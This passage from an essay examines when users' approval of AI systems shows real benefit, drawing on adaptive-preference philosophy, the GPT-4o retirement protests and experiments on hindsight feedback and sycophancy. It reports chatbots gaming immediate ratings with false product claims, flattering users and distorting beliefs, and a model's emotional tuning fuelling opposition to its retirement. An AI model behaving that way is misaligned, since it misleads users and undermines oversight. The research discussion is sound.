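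In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn's argument does not show that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. In any case, the argument concerns autonomy, whereas the second premise is about benefit. If a canteen gives its customers a taste for salad by putting it first, without their noticing, the salad is still good for them.

Enoch, who is far more suspicious of adaptive preferences than Bruckner, also doubts that their history changes what satisfying them does for a person. If a preference is like an itch, a person has a reason to satisfy it however it arose. A theory could count only preferences that respond to good reasons, but then those reasons would explain most of why satisfying the preferences benefits the person, and the theory could drop the preferences.

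Dorsey (2018) goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, arguing that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. Dorsey takes no position on whether they are problematic. Suppose two people talk to a companion app until four every morning and are too tired to work. One has no friends, and the other has a dozen but ignores them. The lack of sleep harms both, but an evaluator who looked only for adaptation would miss the harm to the one with friends.

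Elizabeth Barnes has warned against using adaptive preferences to explain away what disabled people say about their own lives. Barnes defends the view that disability is a "mere difference", which means that being disabled doesn't by itself make someone worse off. Many disabled people say something similar. A critic who dismisses this as adaptation has to assume that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes responds to two critics who think the mere-difference view can't explain why it would be wrong to cause a disability. But the warning about circular reasoning holds even if these critics are right. An evaluator makes the same mistake by calling users' contentment adapted on the grounds that nobody could really be happy with a chatbot for company.

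These objections show that the second premise is too strong, because adaptive preferences are often good guides to what benefits people. But if users would have come to approve of a system whether or not it was good for them, their approval is little evidence that it is. In the second office, for example, 80% of the people who didn't benefit approved anyway. To discount approval, an evaluator needs some evidence that it is insensitive in this way, and showing that users had few options isn't enough.

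### Whether anyone may override the preference

Even if an evaluator finds that users' approval is weak evidence that a system benefits them, that finding alone doesn't justify taking the system away or changing it against their wishes. Enoch's distinction between two kinds of autonomy helps explain why. People have sovereignty over a matter if they have the last word on it, and non-alienation if what happens fits their deepest commitments. A doctor who secretly treats a patient in line with the patient's values violates only the patient's sovereignty.

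Enoch thinks that preferences can be less fully a person's own when injustice towards that person has shaped them. His main example is a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, because her society has taught her to prefer this. The fox's preference doesn't have this problem, since nobody has wronged him. It would if the grapes had been his and someone had taken them away.

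Whether injustice makes a preference less a person's own depends partly on how it shaped the preference. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano and they come to love playing it, the love of music is still their own. The degree also depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. People can later make such a preference their own, perhaps by seeing clearly where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

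Enoch concludes from this that respect for autonomy, one of the usual reasons for leaving people's choices alone, is a weaker reason, and perhaps no reason at all, when injustice has shaped the choice. He calls this conclusion dangerous, but it does not by itself justify interfering. Interventions often fail, outsiders can seldom be sure how a preference arose, and finding out may require intolerable prying. If someone is simply making the best of bad options, the reasons against interfering are as strong as ever, because interfering would take away the best option they have.

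Choosing the best of several bad options doesn't mean accepting that the options were fair. An employee who agrees to use the assistant rather than work by hand hasn't agreed to the removal of the old software. The same holds for consent based on values someone has learned. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a patient who agrees to risky surgery because everyone around them has always taught that only productive lives have value. The patient sincerely wants the operation, but a surgeon who relied on that consent alone might still act badly.

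Whether someone's preference is rational is a separate question from what they are owed. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's interests from those that are a poor guide to just policy, and counts only the first kind as irrational. A benefits claimant may reasonably be content with an automated claims assistant that takes three weeks to answer, but the agency can't cite that contentment as proof that three weeks is good enough.

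### Three users who approve

A widower who lives alone might say that his companion app is all the company he needs. If he means that the app is better than a silent flat, he is almost certainly right, and an evaluator should believe him. He might instead mean that he wouldn't want friends even if he could have them, which may be sour grapes. That preference would fit Khader's definition if the lack of human contact were harming him and he would probably want such contact again once it was available.

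The reason for his isolation also matters. Nobody has wronged him if his friends have died, but if the app has falsely told him that his daughter doesn't care about him, the operator has helped to create the preference that it now reports as satisfaction. That would justify stopping the app from lying. Shutting it down would leave him in the silent flat, so anyone who wanted to do that would first need to have something better to offer and to ask him.

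A blind translator who uses an AI assistant to read her post and describe unfamiliar rooms presents a very different case. She has tried paid readers and helpful neighbours, and prefers the assistant because it is always available and she doesn't have to worry about people gossiping about her bank statements. Limited options helped shape this preference, since she might not need the assistant if her bank sent accessible letters. But she knows that, has compared the alternatives and can explain her choice. Her approval is therefore good evidence, and probably better than that of a sighted reviewer who tried the assistant for an afternoon.

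Discounting her opinion because she depends on the assistant would also do her a particular injustice. Begon notes the worry that doubting people's strongly held preferences calls their rationality into question and further marginalises groups that are already marginalised. But the user's five-star rating doesn't excuse her bank for continuing to send letters she can't read.

The third user is a trainee accountant who lets an assistant make every judgement and is delighted with it. At first this approval is not adaptive, because beginners are often right to defer to something more skilled, and the trainee could still learn to do the work. After two years of deferring, the approval may have become adaptive. The trainee can no longer prepare accounts unaided, and now says that nobody would want to. The assistant has helped to remove the option of working without it, so the trainee's approval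 no longer reflects a meaningful comparison between the two.

The trainee's early approval is decent evidence that the assistant saves time but poor evidence of how much the trainee is learning, because beginners can't easily tell what they are failing to learn. An employer may insist on some unaided practice whatever the trainee prefers. The employer can justify this by pointing to what clients need from a qualified accountant, without claiming to know what the trainee really wants.

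### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI switched the default model in ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Many users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In early 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February, and users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that some users described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors cold and soulless.

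OpenAI said in January 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o because nearly all use had moved to newer models, only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and it had built the warmth people missed into the newer models. Those are ordinary business reasons, and a company can't run every old model forever. But the 0.1% figure partly reflects limited access, because only paying customers could still choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and they had to select it themselves. It also represents hundreds of thousands of people, since the service has hundreds of millions of users.

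Attachment was only one of the users' reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of a relationship with the model, such as companionship, in 27% of them. Only 6.3% combined this with practical dependence. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around its output. Others objected to losing the choice, whatever the merits of the new model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

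*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of roughly 57,400 posts by theme. About 15% concerned experiences with GPT-4o, including practical support and creative work as well as companionship. A similar share was about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it, and nearly 10% was about users' rights and the governance of AI. People also discussed how much notice they got and whether the replacement was ready.

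Comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) show the same range. One Japanese user had cried all morning over the loss of a friend. An English-speaking user complained that the new version reasoned poorly and contradicted itself. Such posts come only from people who cared enough to write, and one person can write dozens, so the percentages don't show how common each reason was among GPT-4o's users.

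*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites research on companion AI to support reading the protests as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. Its main finding about the models is that their empathy did not change. If that is right, users who said the new models had lost their empathy were mistaken. The finding does not bear on complaints about disrupted work or lost choice.

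The same paper reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The warning is especially relevant because OpenAI had already withdrawn one GPT-4o update, in April 2025, for flattering users. If the model helped cause the protests, they are weaker evidence that it was good for the protesters. But users would also protest if a company withdrew a model that had really helped them, so we can't tell from the protests alone whether this one did.

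The protesters' preference for GPT-4o over GPT-5 was probably not adaptive. The fox stops wanting what he can't have, whereas these users still wanted GPT-4o after OpenAI had taken it away and given them a newer model. Users who complained in August but thought by Christmas that GPT-4o had never been much good are closer to the fox, though they may simply have found the newer model better. Some of the protesters may still have had an adaptive preference for GPT-4o over human company.

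Enoch's distinction between interfering with a choice and accommodating it helps clarify what OpenAI owed GPT-4o's users. A company that stops offering a model isn't interfering with its users' choices, but people sometimes have reason to help others pursue even a slightly unwise project. People who had built their work around GPT-4o had a good claim to notice and time to adjust. So did people who were attached to it, since losing it suddenly would hurt them whether or not the attachment was good for them. If OpenAI had wanted to retire the model for the users' own sake, Khader's approach would have required it to ask them first what they used GPT-4o for and what they would do without it.

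### Negotiated standards in place of preferences

Deciding which users have adapted is slow, uncertain and intrusive. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose a way to rely on it less. They criticise the common assumption that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people want and should want, when it satisfies human preferences. Much of this work models people as choosing an option c with a probability that depends on its expected value to them:

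P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

U is the value the person places on the outcome, E is the average over uncertain outcomes, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, they choose at random. With two options and β equal to 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models. It has no term for how the person came to value an outcome, so a given U has the same effect whether they compared ten products or got used to the only one available.

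Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that preferences change over time and between situations. They therefore propose aligning each system with standards that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in it has negotiated and agreed on. A system with a narrow task would follow standards for that task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. They present this as a research agenda and do not claim that their argument is decisive.

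For a companion app, users, their families, clinicians and the developer might agree that the app must never discourage people from seeing friends, and that the developer must give three months' notice before withdrawing it. An app that tells the widower his daughter doesn't care about him would then fail, however highly he rates it. Nobody would have to establish whether his contentment is sincere, adapted or mistaken. His ratings would still be useful for things he is well placed to judge, such as whether the app is easy to use or good company.

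Research on recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for people, has a similar gap. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that researchers justify recommendations as satisfying users' preferences but lack a coherent account of how choices, preferences and welfare are connected.

Negotiation brings back some of the problems it was meant to avoid. People who depend on a system are in a weak position to bargain over it. If an employer chairs the meeting, staff may praise the draft standards for the same reasons they praise the assistant. And if they have never known anything better, they may sincerely ask for too little. A list of capabilities, like Nussbaum's, could set a minimum that the parties can't bargain away, but someone would still have to decide what to include.

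A more general objection to discounting approval is that it gives developers power over users. A company that may decide which opinions are authentic can dismiss any it finds inconvenient. It could treat approval of a new model as a success and blame any protests on users' excessive attachment to the old one. No reaction would then count against the company, and users who objected to this reasoning would only seem more attached.

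Giving less weight to the widower's praise is more serious in training than in an evaluator's report. The report leaves his app as it was, but training changes it, so the developer may override his preference without telling him. Discounting his praise in training therefore needs a stronger justification and some way for users to object.

Taking all approval at face value doesn't remove the company's power either, because the company helps decide what users can choose from. It could retire a popular product, wait six months and then report that customers are happy with the replacement. To limit both kinds of abuse, a company could publish its rule for discounting ratings before it collects any, report the unadjusted scores alongside the adjusted ones and let an outside body decide disputed cases. The rule should apply equally to praise and complaints. Under that rule, OpenAI could have discounted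 some of the protesters' attachment to GPT-4o only if it had also been willing to discount the later contentment of users left with the newer models.

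## Testing whether approval survives better options, time and information

An evaluator can test whether users would approve of a system regardless of its quality by changing something about their situation and asking them again. The evaluator can offer a real alternative, wait until users know how the system's advice turned out, or tell them something they didn't know the first time. The answers must always be private, because an employee who fears the head of department will give the top rating each time.

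### An alternative that people actually try

People may ignore a better option even when it is free. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, whom they followed for 18 months from late 2015. They set aside the 331 who already had software for getting round China's internet censorship. They gave about two-thirds of the rest, chosen at random, a free subscription to a fast, reliable tool of this kind that normally cost $25 a month.

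Despite repeated reminders, only 55% of the students who were given only the tool for bypassing censorship activated it. They weren't just ignoring the researchers' messages, because 86% of the students who won a free video streaming account activated it within a week. Among students who actively used the tool for bypassing censorship, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news sites.

Other students got the tool along with four months of encouragement. For the first two months, they received newsletters about blocked websites and how their reporting differed from Chinese coverage, but these had little effect on what students read. They were then offered four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Those who had activated the tool began to spend 5.6 minutes a week on the site. Most of the increase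 continued after the payments ended, and when the free subscriptions ran out, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew.

Their opinions changed too. The newly exposed students reported 21.3% less trust in China's government than students without access and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

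Fear doesn't seem to explain why the students had shown so little interest before. In the first survey, Chen and Yang asked half of them directly whether they completely trusted the central government, and 68.9% said no. A list experiment with the other half put the figure at 69.7%. The students also knew that the researchers were logging their browsing of foreign sites, and most of those who used the tool still looked at pornography with it at least once. Chen and Yang concluded that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news. Yang told the American Economic Association that people worried about censorship need to consider the demand for information as well as the supply.

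An employer that leaves the old software on a server and sees nobody open it could wrongly conclude that staff prefer the AI assistant, the same kind of mistake that free access alone would have encouraged in Chen and Yang's study. In a fairer test, the employer would ask for volunteers and randomly assign half of them to do real work in the old software for a month, with training and paid time to relearn it. All the volunteers would then choose privately which one to keep. Chen and Yang also sent their newsletters and quizzes to some students who had no access to the blocked sites, to check whether the encouragement alone was changing opinions. The employer could likewise send some staff the training material without the software.

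We can't tell how far the students in the experiment changed their minds because they had more choice and how far because they had learned something, since a newspaper is both an alternative to other newspapers and a source of facts. Old office software doesn't have this problem, but an alternative chatbot might if it told users what the first one had got wrong.

### A month without the product

An evaluator can also take the product away for a while. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They reported higher well-being, knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than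 before and valued it less.

Economists often measure the value of a free product by asking how much money people would want to give it up. Allcott and colleagues suggest that such figures may overstate the benefit, because people wanted less once they had tried living without Facebook. If the same holds for AI companions, users who say they couldn't manage without one are partly guessing, because they haven't recently tried.

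But people might also value something less after a break because they are playing down what they had to go without. The rise in well-being is some evidence against this, since it suggests that the break did people some good. The fall in news knowledge shows that a break can also have drawbacks, and people may not notice that they know less.

A break could also harm someone like the widower with the companion app, and an evaluator shouldn't risk that to get a cleaner measurement. It would be safer to recruit people who already want a break, let them go back whenever they like, and count how many do. Evaluators would learn little about the most dependent users this way, because few of them would volunteer.

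### Users who wish the product did not exist

Offering one person a way out of using a product can misjudge their approval of it when everyone else stays. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) defines such a trap as a product that people use mainly because others do, although they would prefer it not to exist. The researchers asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. To discourage exaggeration, they told students that they would later draw a sum at random and make real offers, but only to those whose answers suggested they would accept. Students who overstated their price therefore risked missing a deal they wanted.

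The table shows average answers from current users, as reported in Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*.

| Who would leave for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, while the researchers ask other participants to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Every participant on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

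The platforms look valuable in the first row, but the last row shows that the average user would pay to be rid of them if everyone else left too. Many who felt this way said they stayed mainly because they feared missing out. Students did not show this pattern with a maps app, which only 5% said they would rather live without.

The number of trapped users is less certain. By the monetary measure, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. The monetary measure was about one campus for a month and the other question was about the whole world, but a 27-point gap for TikTok is large. The participants were all students, who may care more than most adults about what their friends post.

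Workplace AI could produce the same kind of trap. Suppose everyone in a department uses an assistant to answer clients within the hour, but they would all prefer the old pace, when they could reply the next morning. No employee would agree to be the only one to give up the assistant, because they would look slow. A trial with individual volunteers would therefore find that staff want to keep it. To detect the trap, the evaluator would have to ask how people would feel if the whole department stopped using the assistant, or switch it off for some departments and compare them with those that still have it.

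These employees haven't adapted, since they know what they dislike. They are also being honest if they say they need the assistant. But their ratings measure something narrower than what the evaluator wants to know, which is whether the assistant has improved their working lives.

All this evidence comes from social media and censored news, and AI systems may be harder to test. An assistant that has learned a user's habits over a year has an advantage over any replacement, so a short trial may measure little more than the inconvenience of starting again. A company also can't learn much by retiring a model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because no similar group of users keeps it for comparison.

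### Asking again when the outcome is known

A user who rates advice as soon as they get it is rating a prediction. For example, an employee who likes a contract summary expects the contract to turn out as the summary describes. Hindsight feedback is a rating the user gives after seeing what happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed how much difference hindsight can make, and proposed a way to train models on hindsight feedback without waiting for real events.

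In simplified form, the two kinds of rating measure

immediate value = Σ b(s) × u(s)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) × u(s).

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as a television having or lacking 8K resolution, and u(s) is how good the purchase is for the buyer in that state. The buyer's belief after talking to the chatbot is b(s), and p(s) is the probability of s according to a source the chatbot's sales talk can't affect.

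Suppose a buyer who needs 8K values a television with 8K at 1 and one without it at −1. The chatbot makes the buyer 90% sure that a certain model has it, so the immediate value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the real chance is 20%, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The chatbot can raise the immediate value to as much as 1 by sounding more confident, but it can raise the hindsight value only by helping the buyer choose better.

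Liang and colleagues turned this into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After each conversation, a language model simulates what the customer would do and what would happen next, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating. Even if the simulation makes mistakes, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading anyone, as long as those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

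They tested the method on small open models that acted as shopping assistants. Each customer had a requirement and three products to choose from, and only the chatbot could see the full specifications. The researchers scored the result as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product failed the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so that paying $500 when $400 would have done scores 0.8.

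When Liang and colleagues trained a model on immediate ratings, its satisfaction scores rose steadily while the customers' real results fell below zero. In one example, this model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while a model trained with simulated hindsight correctly said that none did. Although both models were trained only on shopping, the hindsight model also did better on every measure in a set of tests for made-up facts, flattery and privacy.

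During training, a larger language model had played the customers and given the ratings, so the researchers recruited 200 people to try the finished chatbots. Each person rated the service on a five-point scale after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again on the same scale. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

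| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | Real result | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

An evaluator who saw only the first column would have judged the two chatbots about equally good, and might have released the worse one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, customers' initial satisfaction had no significant link to how well their purchases turned out.

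This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss serious faults, but the setting made hindsight unusually easy. The researchers gave participants their requirements, the purchases weren't real, and participants learned the outcome within minutes. The results of advice about a career or a divorce may take years to appear, and by then many other things will have influenced them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such long chains of events. Someone also has to choose which outcomes to simulate. If a developer simulated whether a companion app cheered up its users that evening, but not whether they still saw their friends a year later, the hindsight ratings would miss any harm to those friendships.

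Judging good advice by its outcome can also be unfair. If an assistant correctly says that each parcel has a 90% chance of arriving by Friday, about one customer in ten will be disappointed and may give the assistant a lower rating. Averaging over many customers helps, because accurate 90% forecasts come true about nine times in ten.

Asking users again later seldom corrects for fear or adaptation, and people who have stopped using the product are likely to be missing from the second survey. Suppose 70 of 100 users like a companion app in January. By July, 40 have stopped using it, and 54 of the remaining 60 say they like it. Approval seems to have risen from 70% to 90%, but if the 40 who left had come to dislike the app, approval among the original 100 has fallen to 54%.

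### Which moment should count

People also change their answers for no obvious reason. *Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, describes a study in which 404 people took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which patient in each pair should get a kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour.

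Ghafouri and colleagues found that ratings of chatbot answers are unsteady too, so some approval may disappear between two surveys even if nothing has happened. An evaluator therefore needs a comparison group. Suppose 200 employees all approved of an assistant's contract summaries. Three months later, the evaluator shows 100 of them, chosen at random, a lawyer's list of what the summaries left out, and then asks all 200 again. If 60 of those who saw the list still approve, and 90 of those who didn't see it do, then about 10 points of the first group's 40-point drop would have happened anyway, and the list explains about 30.

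Some of the changes in the kidney study were systematic. Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have been tired, which would favor the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which from the choices alone, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

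They leave open whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or some mixture, because the answer depends on why the person changed. In the shopping study, the later rating should clearly count, because the buyer wanted 8K both times and knew more the second time. The choice is harder when the person's standards have changed. A user might be grateful when a chatbot encourages them to leave a job, regret leaving a month later when money is short, and be glad again after two years. No single one of these reactions settles whether the encouragement was good.

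I think an evaluator should give priority to the later rating when the user can point to something they have learned, and otherwise report both. The rating dates also need to be fixed in advance, because a company that could choose them afterwards would pick the month when users were happiest.

### Harm that users do not notice

Waiting works only if users eventually find out what went wrong, and sometimes they never do. Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model then flagged those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

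An assistant might distort beliefs by confirming a user's suspicion that the neighbours are spying on them. It might distort value judgements by declaring a partner toxic without asking what the user wants from the relationship, or distort actions by writing a break-up message that the user sends word for word. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

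| What the conversation affected | Risk of distortion | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The first row is the most worrying, because people who had apparently come to believe something false still liked the conversation more than usual. A separate random sample of conversations included users who had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of such beliefs, and most of them showed no regret. To the user, a conversation that has just confirmed a false suspicion feels much like one that has revealed the truth, so they have no reason to press thumbs-down.

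The low ratings in the other two rows show that users give low ratings when they have noticed harm. They don't show that users usually notice when they have acted against their own values, because the model used signs of regret to decide whether this had happened. A user who wrote "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent was likely to be flagged and also likely to press thumbs-down. Someone who sent a similar message and never thought about it again would probably not be flagged.

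These ratings are also hard to interpret because most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the sympathetic opening and not the bad advice that followed. Above all, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who go to a chatbot for reassurance may rate it highly whatever it tells them. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so the topic alone is less likely to explain it, but differences between users still might.

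### Flattery that earns a higher rating

An experiment can supply the missing comparison by randomly assigning the answers people get. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. On questions asking for personal advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do about 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

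The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either backed them or disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

Participants who got the flattering version rated its quality 9% to 15% higher and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back. They also felt more certain they were in the right and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, with the smallest drop in the live chat. Half of the flattered participants apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 75% of the rest.

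Some participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", which suggests that they hadn't recognised the flattery. Telling them where the reply came from didn't help. In one experiment, the researchers showed everyone the same replies but said that some were by a person and others by an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less and gave it lower ratings, but its flattery influenced their view of the quarrel just as much. An "AI-generated" label may therefore lower approval without protecting users from the effects of flattery.

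Because Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, generous raters can't explain the higher scores. The experiments can't show whether every participant was worse off. In the live chats, nobody had an independent account of the conflict, and some people who declined to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral answers as support. The gap in ratings may therefore come partly from people disliking criticism, as well as from their liking flattery.

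Neither study told users what they had missed and then asked them to rate the answer again. After the first rating, an evaluator could show a random half of the participants the other person's side of the quarrel, or the reply that disagreed with them. All participants would then rate the answer again. If ratings of the flattering reply fell much further in the half that saw the new information, the original approval depended on not having it.

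Whoever runs such a test has to choose what information to show users, and can easily choose it to get a particular result. A rival company could show only an assistant's worst mistakes, and the assistant's maker could show only its best answers. An outside expert could instead check a random sample of answers and show users all the findings, good and bad. Some users will reject a correction, particularly if they now believe that the people correcting them are part of a plot, and their approval would survive the test without being well informed.

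### Reading the results together

The table shows how each kind of approval would typically respond. All four columns assume that users answer in private.

| Kind of approval | Asked in private | After a proper trial of an alternative | After the outcome is known | After learning what the system got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified | Falls | Little further change | Little further change | Little further change |
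| Adapted | Stays high | Often falls | Usually stays high | Usually stays high |
| Misled | Stays high | Falls if the alternative reveals the mistake | Falls if the outcome is bad and the user can see why | Falls, unless the user rejects the correction |
| Informed | Stays high | Stays high | Stays high on average | Stays high |

Real results will seldom be this clear, and a change of mind after trying an alternative is the hardest to interpret. An employee who prefers the old software after using it for a month may have recovered a preference that the assistant had displaced, or may simply have got used to the old software, as they had earlier got used to the assistant. Similarly, a defender of censorship could say that the students in Beijing had merely adapted to the *New York Times*. There is reason to trust the students' later opinions more because they knew more about events, not because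 they had changed their minds.

The evaluator can learn more by having people switch in both directions. Suppose 100 new recruits start with the assistant and another 100 with the old software, and they swap after three months, so everyone has used both after six. If 70% of each group prefers whichever tool it used last, then people are mostly choosing out of habit, and their preferences are weak evidence of which tool is better. If 70% of both groups prefer the old software, habit can't be the main reason.

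Approval that stays high throughout is also ambiguous. The blind translator would still approve of the assistant because her opinion of it is right. The trainee accountant might ask for the assistant back merely because a month of preparing accounts without it would be miserable. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator would have to look at what each person can do without the assistant, or give the trainee long enough to learn the job.

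A fall in approval doesn't prove that the system is bad for its users either. An employee who finds out that the assistant's summary left out the penalty clause may lower their rating from five stars to two. But if the colleague who used to summarise contracts missed such clauses twice as often, the employee is still better off with the assistant. The evaluator should show staff both error rates before asking them to choose.

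## How much weight praise and complaints should carry

An evaluator who can't run all these tests may have only a satisfaction score, a few complaints and a rough idea of how many users are afraid to criticise the system. The evaluator can use simple arithmetic to work out how far to trust each one. The AI systems in the examples are invented, but the methods come from research on surveys, medical tests and online marketplaces.

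### From stated to private approval

This arithmetic is easier if the falsification rate, f, is a share of the users who privately disapprove rather than of all users. In the office where 85% of staff said they were satisfied but only 60% were, 25 of every 40 dissatisfied employees were pretending, so f is 62.5% rather than 25%.

Let a be the share of users who privately approve, and suppose they all say so. The rest, 1 − a, disapprove, and a share f of them claim to approve. Stated approval, s, is then

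s = a + (1 − a)f,

which rearranges to

a = (s − f) / (1 − f).

Suppose staff can choose whether to use assistant A, while assistant B is compulsory.

| Assistant | Private approval (a) | Falsification rate (f) | Stated approval (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 73% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 80% |

B scores 7 points higher, although the share of users who like it is 20 points lower. Growing fear can also make approval appear to improve. If f for B had been 50% a year earlier, stated approval would have been 75%, and the company could report a five-point improvement even though no one's opinion of B had changed.

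The formula is a special case of a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the full correction to language models that grade other models' answers. These graders pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones. If we assume they never fail a right one, the correction reduces to the formula for a. Lee and colleagues can measure a grader's errors by having people mark a sample of the same answers. Someone evaluating approval has no such answer key and has to estimate f from list experiments and similar methods, which have wide margins of error.

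Those errors can badly distort the result. For assistant B, an evaluator who guesses that f is 50% will estimate private approval at 60%, while one who guesses 70% will estimate it at 33%. Dividing by 1 − f also magnifies errors more as f grows. A 2-point error in stated approval becomes a 5-point error in private approval when f is 60%, and a 20-point error when f is 90%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this type of correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

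Some guesses give impossible answers. If the evaluator guesses 85% for assistant B, private approval comes out at −33%. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, similarly got −4.5 patients in one category when they corrected the results of a trial of sildenafil (Viagra). For assistant B, a negative answer means the guess is too high, because stated approval would equal f if nobody privately approved and would be higher if anyone did.

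### Setting limits when f is unknown

If the evaluator knows nothing about f, private approval of assistant B could be anything from 0 to 80%, and surveying more people in the same way wouldn't narrow the range. Statisticians call this partial identification. In *Skip sequencing*, Manski and Molinari (2008) point out that researchers can learn nothing about the truth from survey answers unless they assume some limit on how often people answer wrongly. In one example, 7.3% of older men in a US survey reported needing help with bathing. If up to a quarter of the men who needed help and up to a quarter of those who didn't answered wrongly, the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 9.7%.

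*Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (Mondal and Wang, 2024) describes two ways to narrow such a range, and both could work for AI systems.

The first method is to ask similar people in different ways. Suppose a company randomly splits the users of assistant B into three groups and gives each a different survey. Stated approval is 80% in a survey that records names, 72% in the employer's anonymous survey and 61% in one run by the union. If dissatisfied people sometimes pretend to be satisfied but never the reverse, private approval can't be higher than 61%. This method gives no lower limit, because some or all of the 61% might still be pretending.

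The second method is to look at people who are under the same pressure but have a worse product. Suppose the company introduces assistant B in stages and decides at random who waits. In a survey that records names, 65% of those still using last year's much poorer version say they are satisfied. Since stated approval is never lower than f, f can be at most 65% in this group. If f is no higher among users of the new version, at least 43% of them privately approve, because (80 − 65) / (100 − 65) is about 0.43. Together, the two methods narrow the range for private approval from 0–80% to 43–61%.

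The second method fails if people with the new version are more afraid to criticise it, for example because a senior manager has just spent a lot of money on it. Borrowing f from a different survey is even riskier. Mondal and Wang cite research in which the probability that people misreported being in a food stamp programme was 23% in one US survey and 50% in another.

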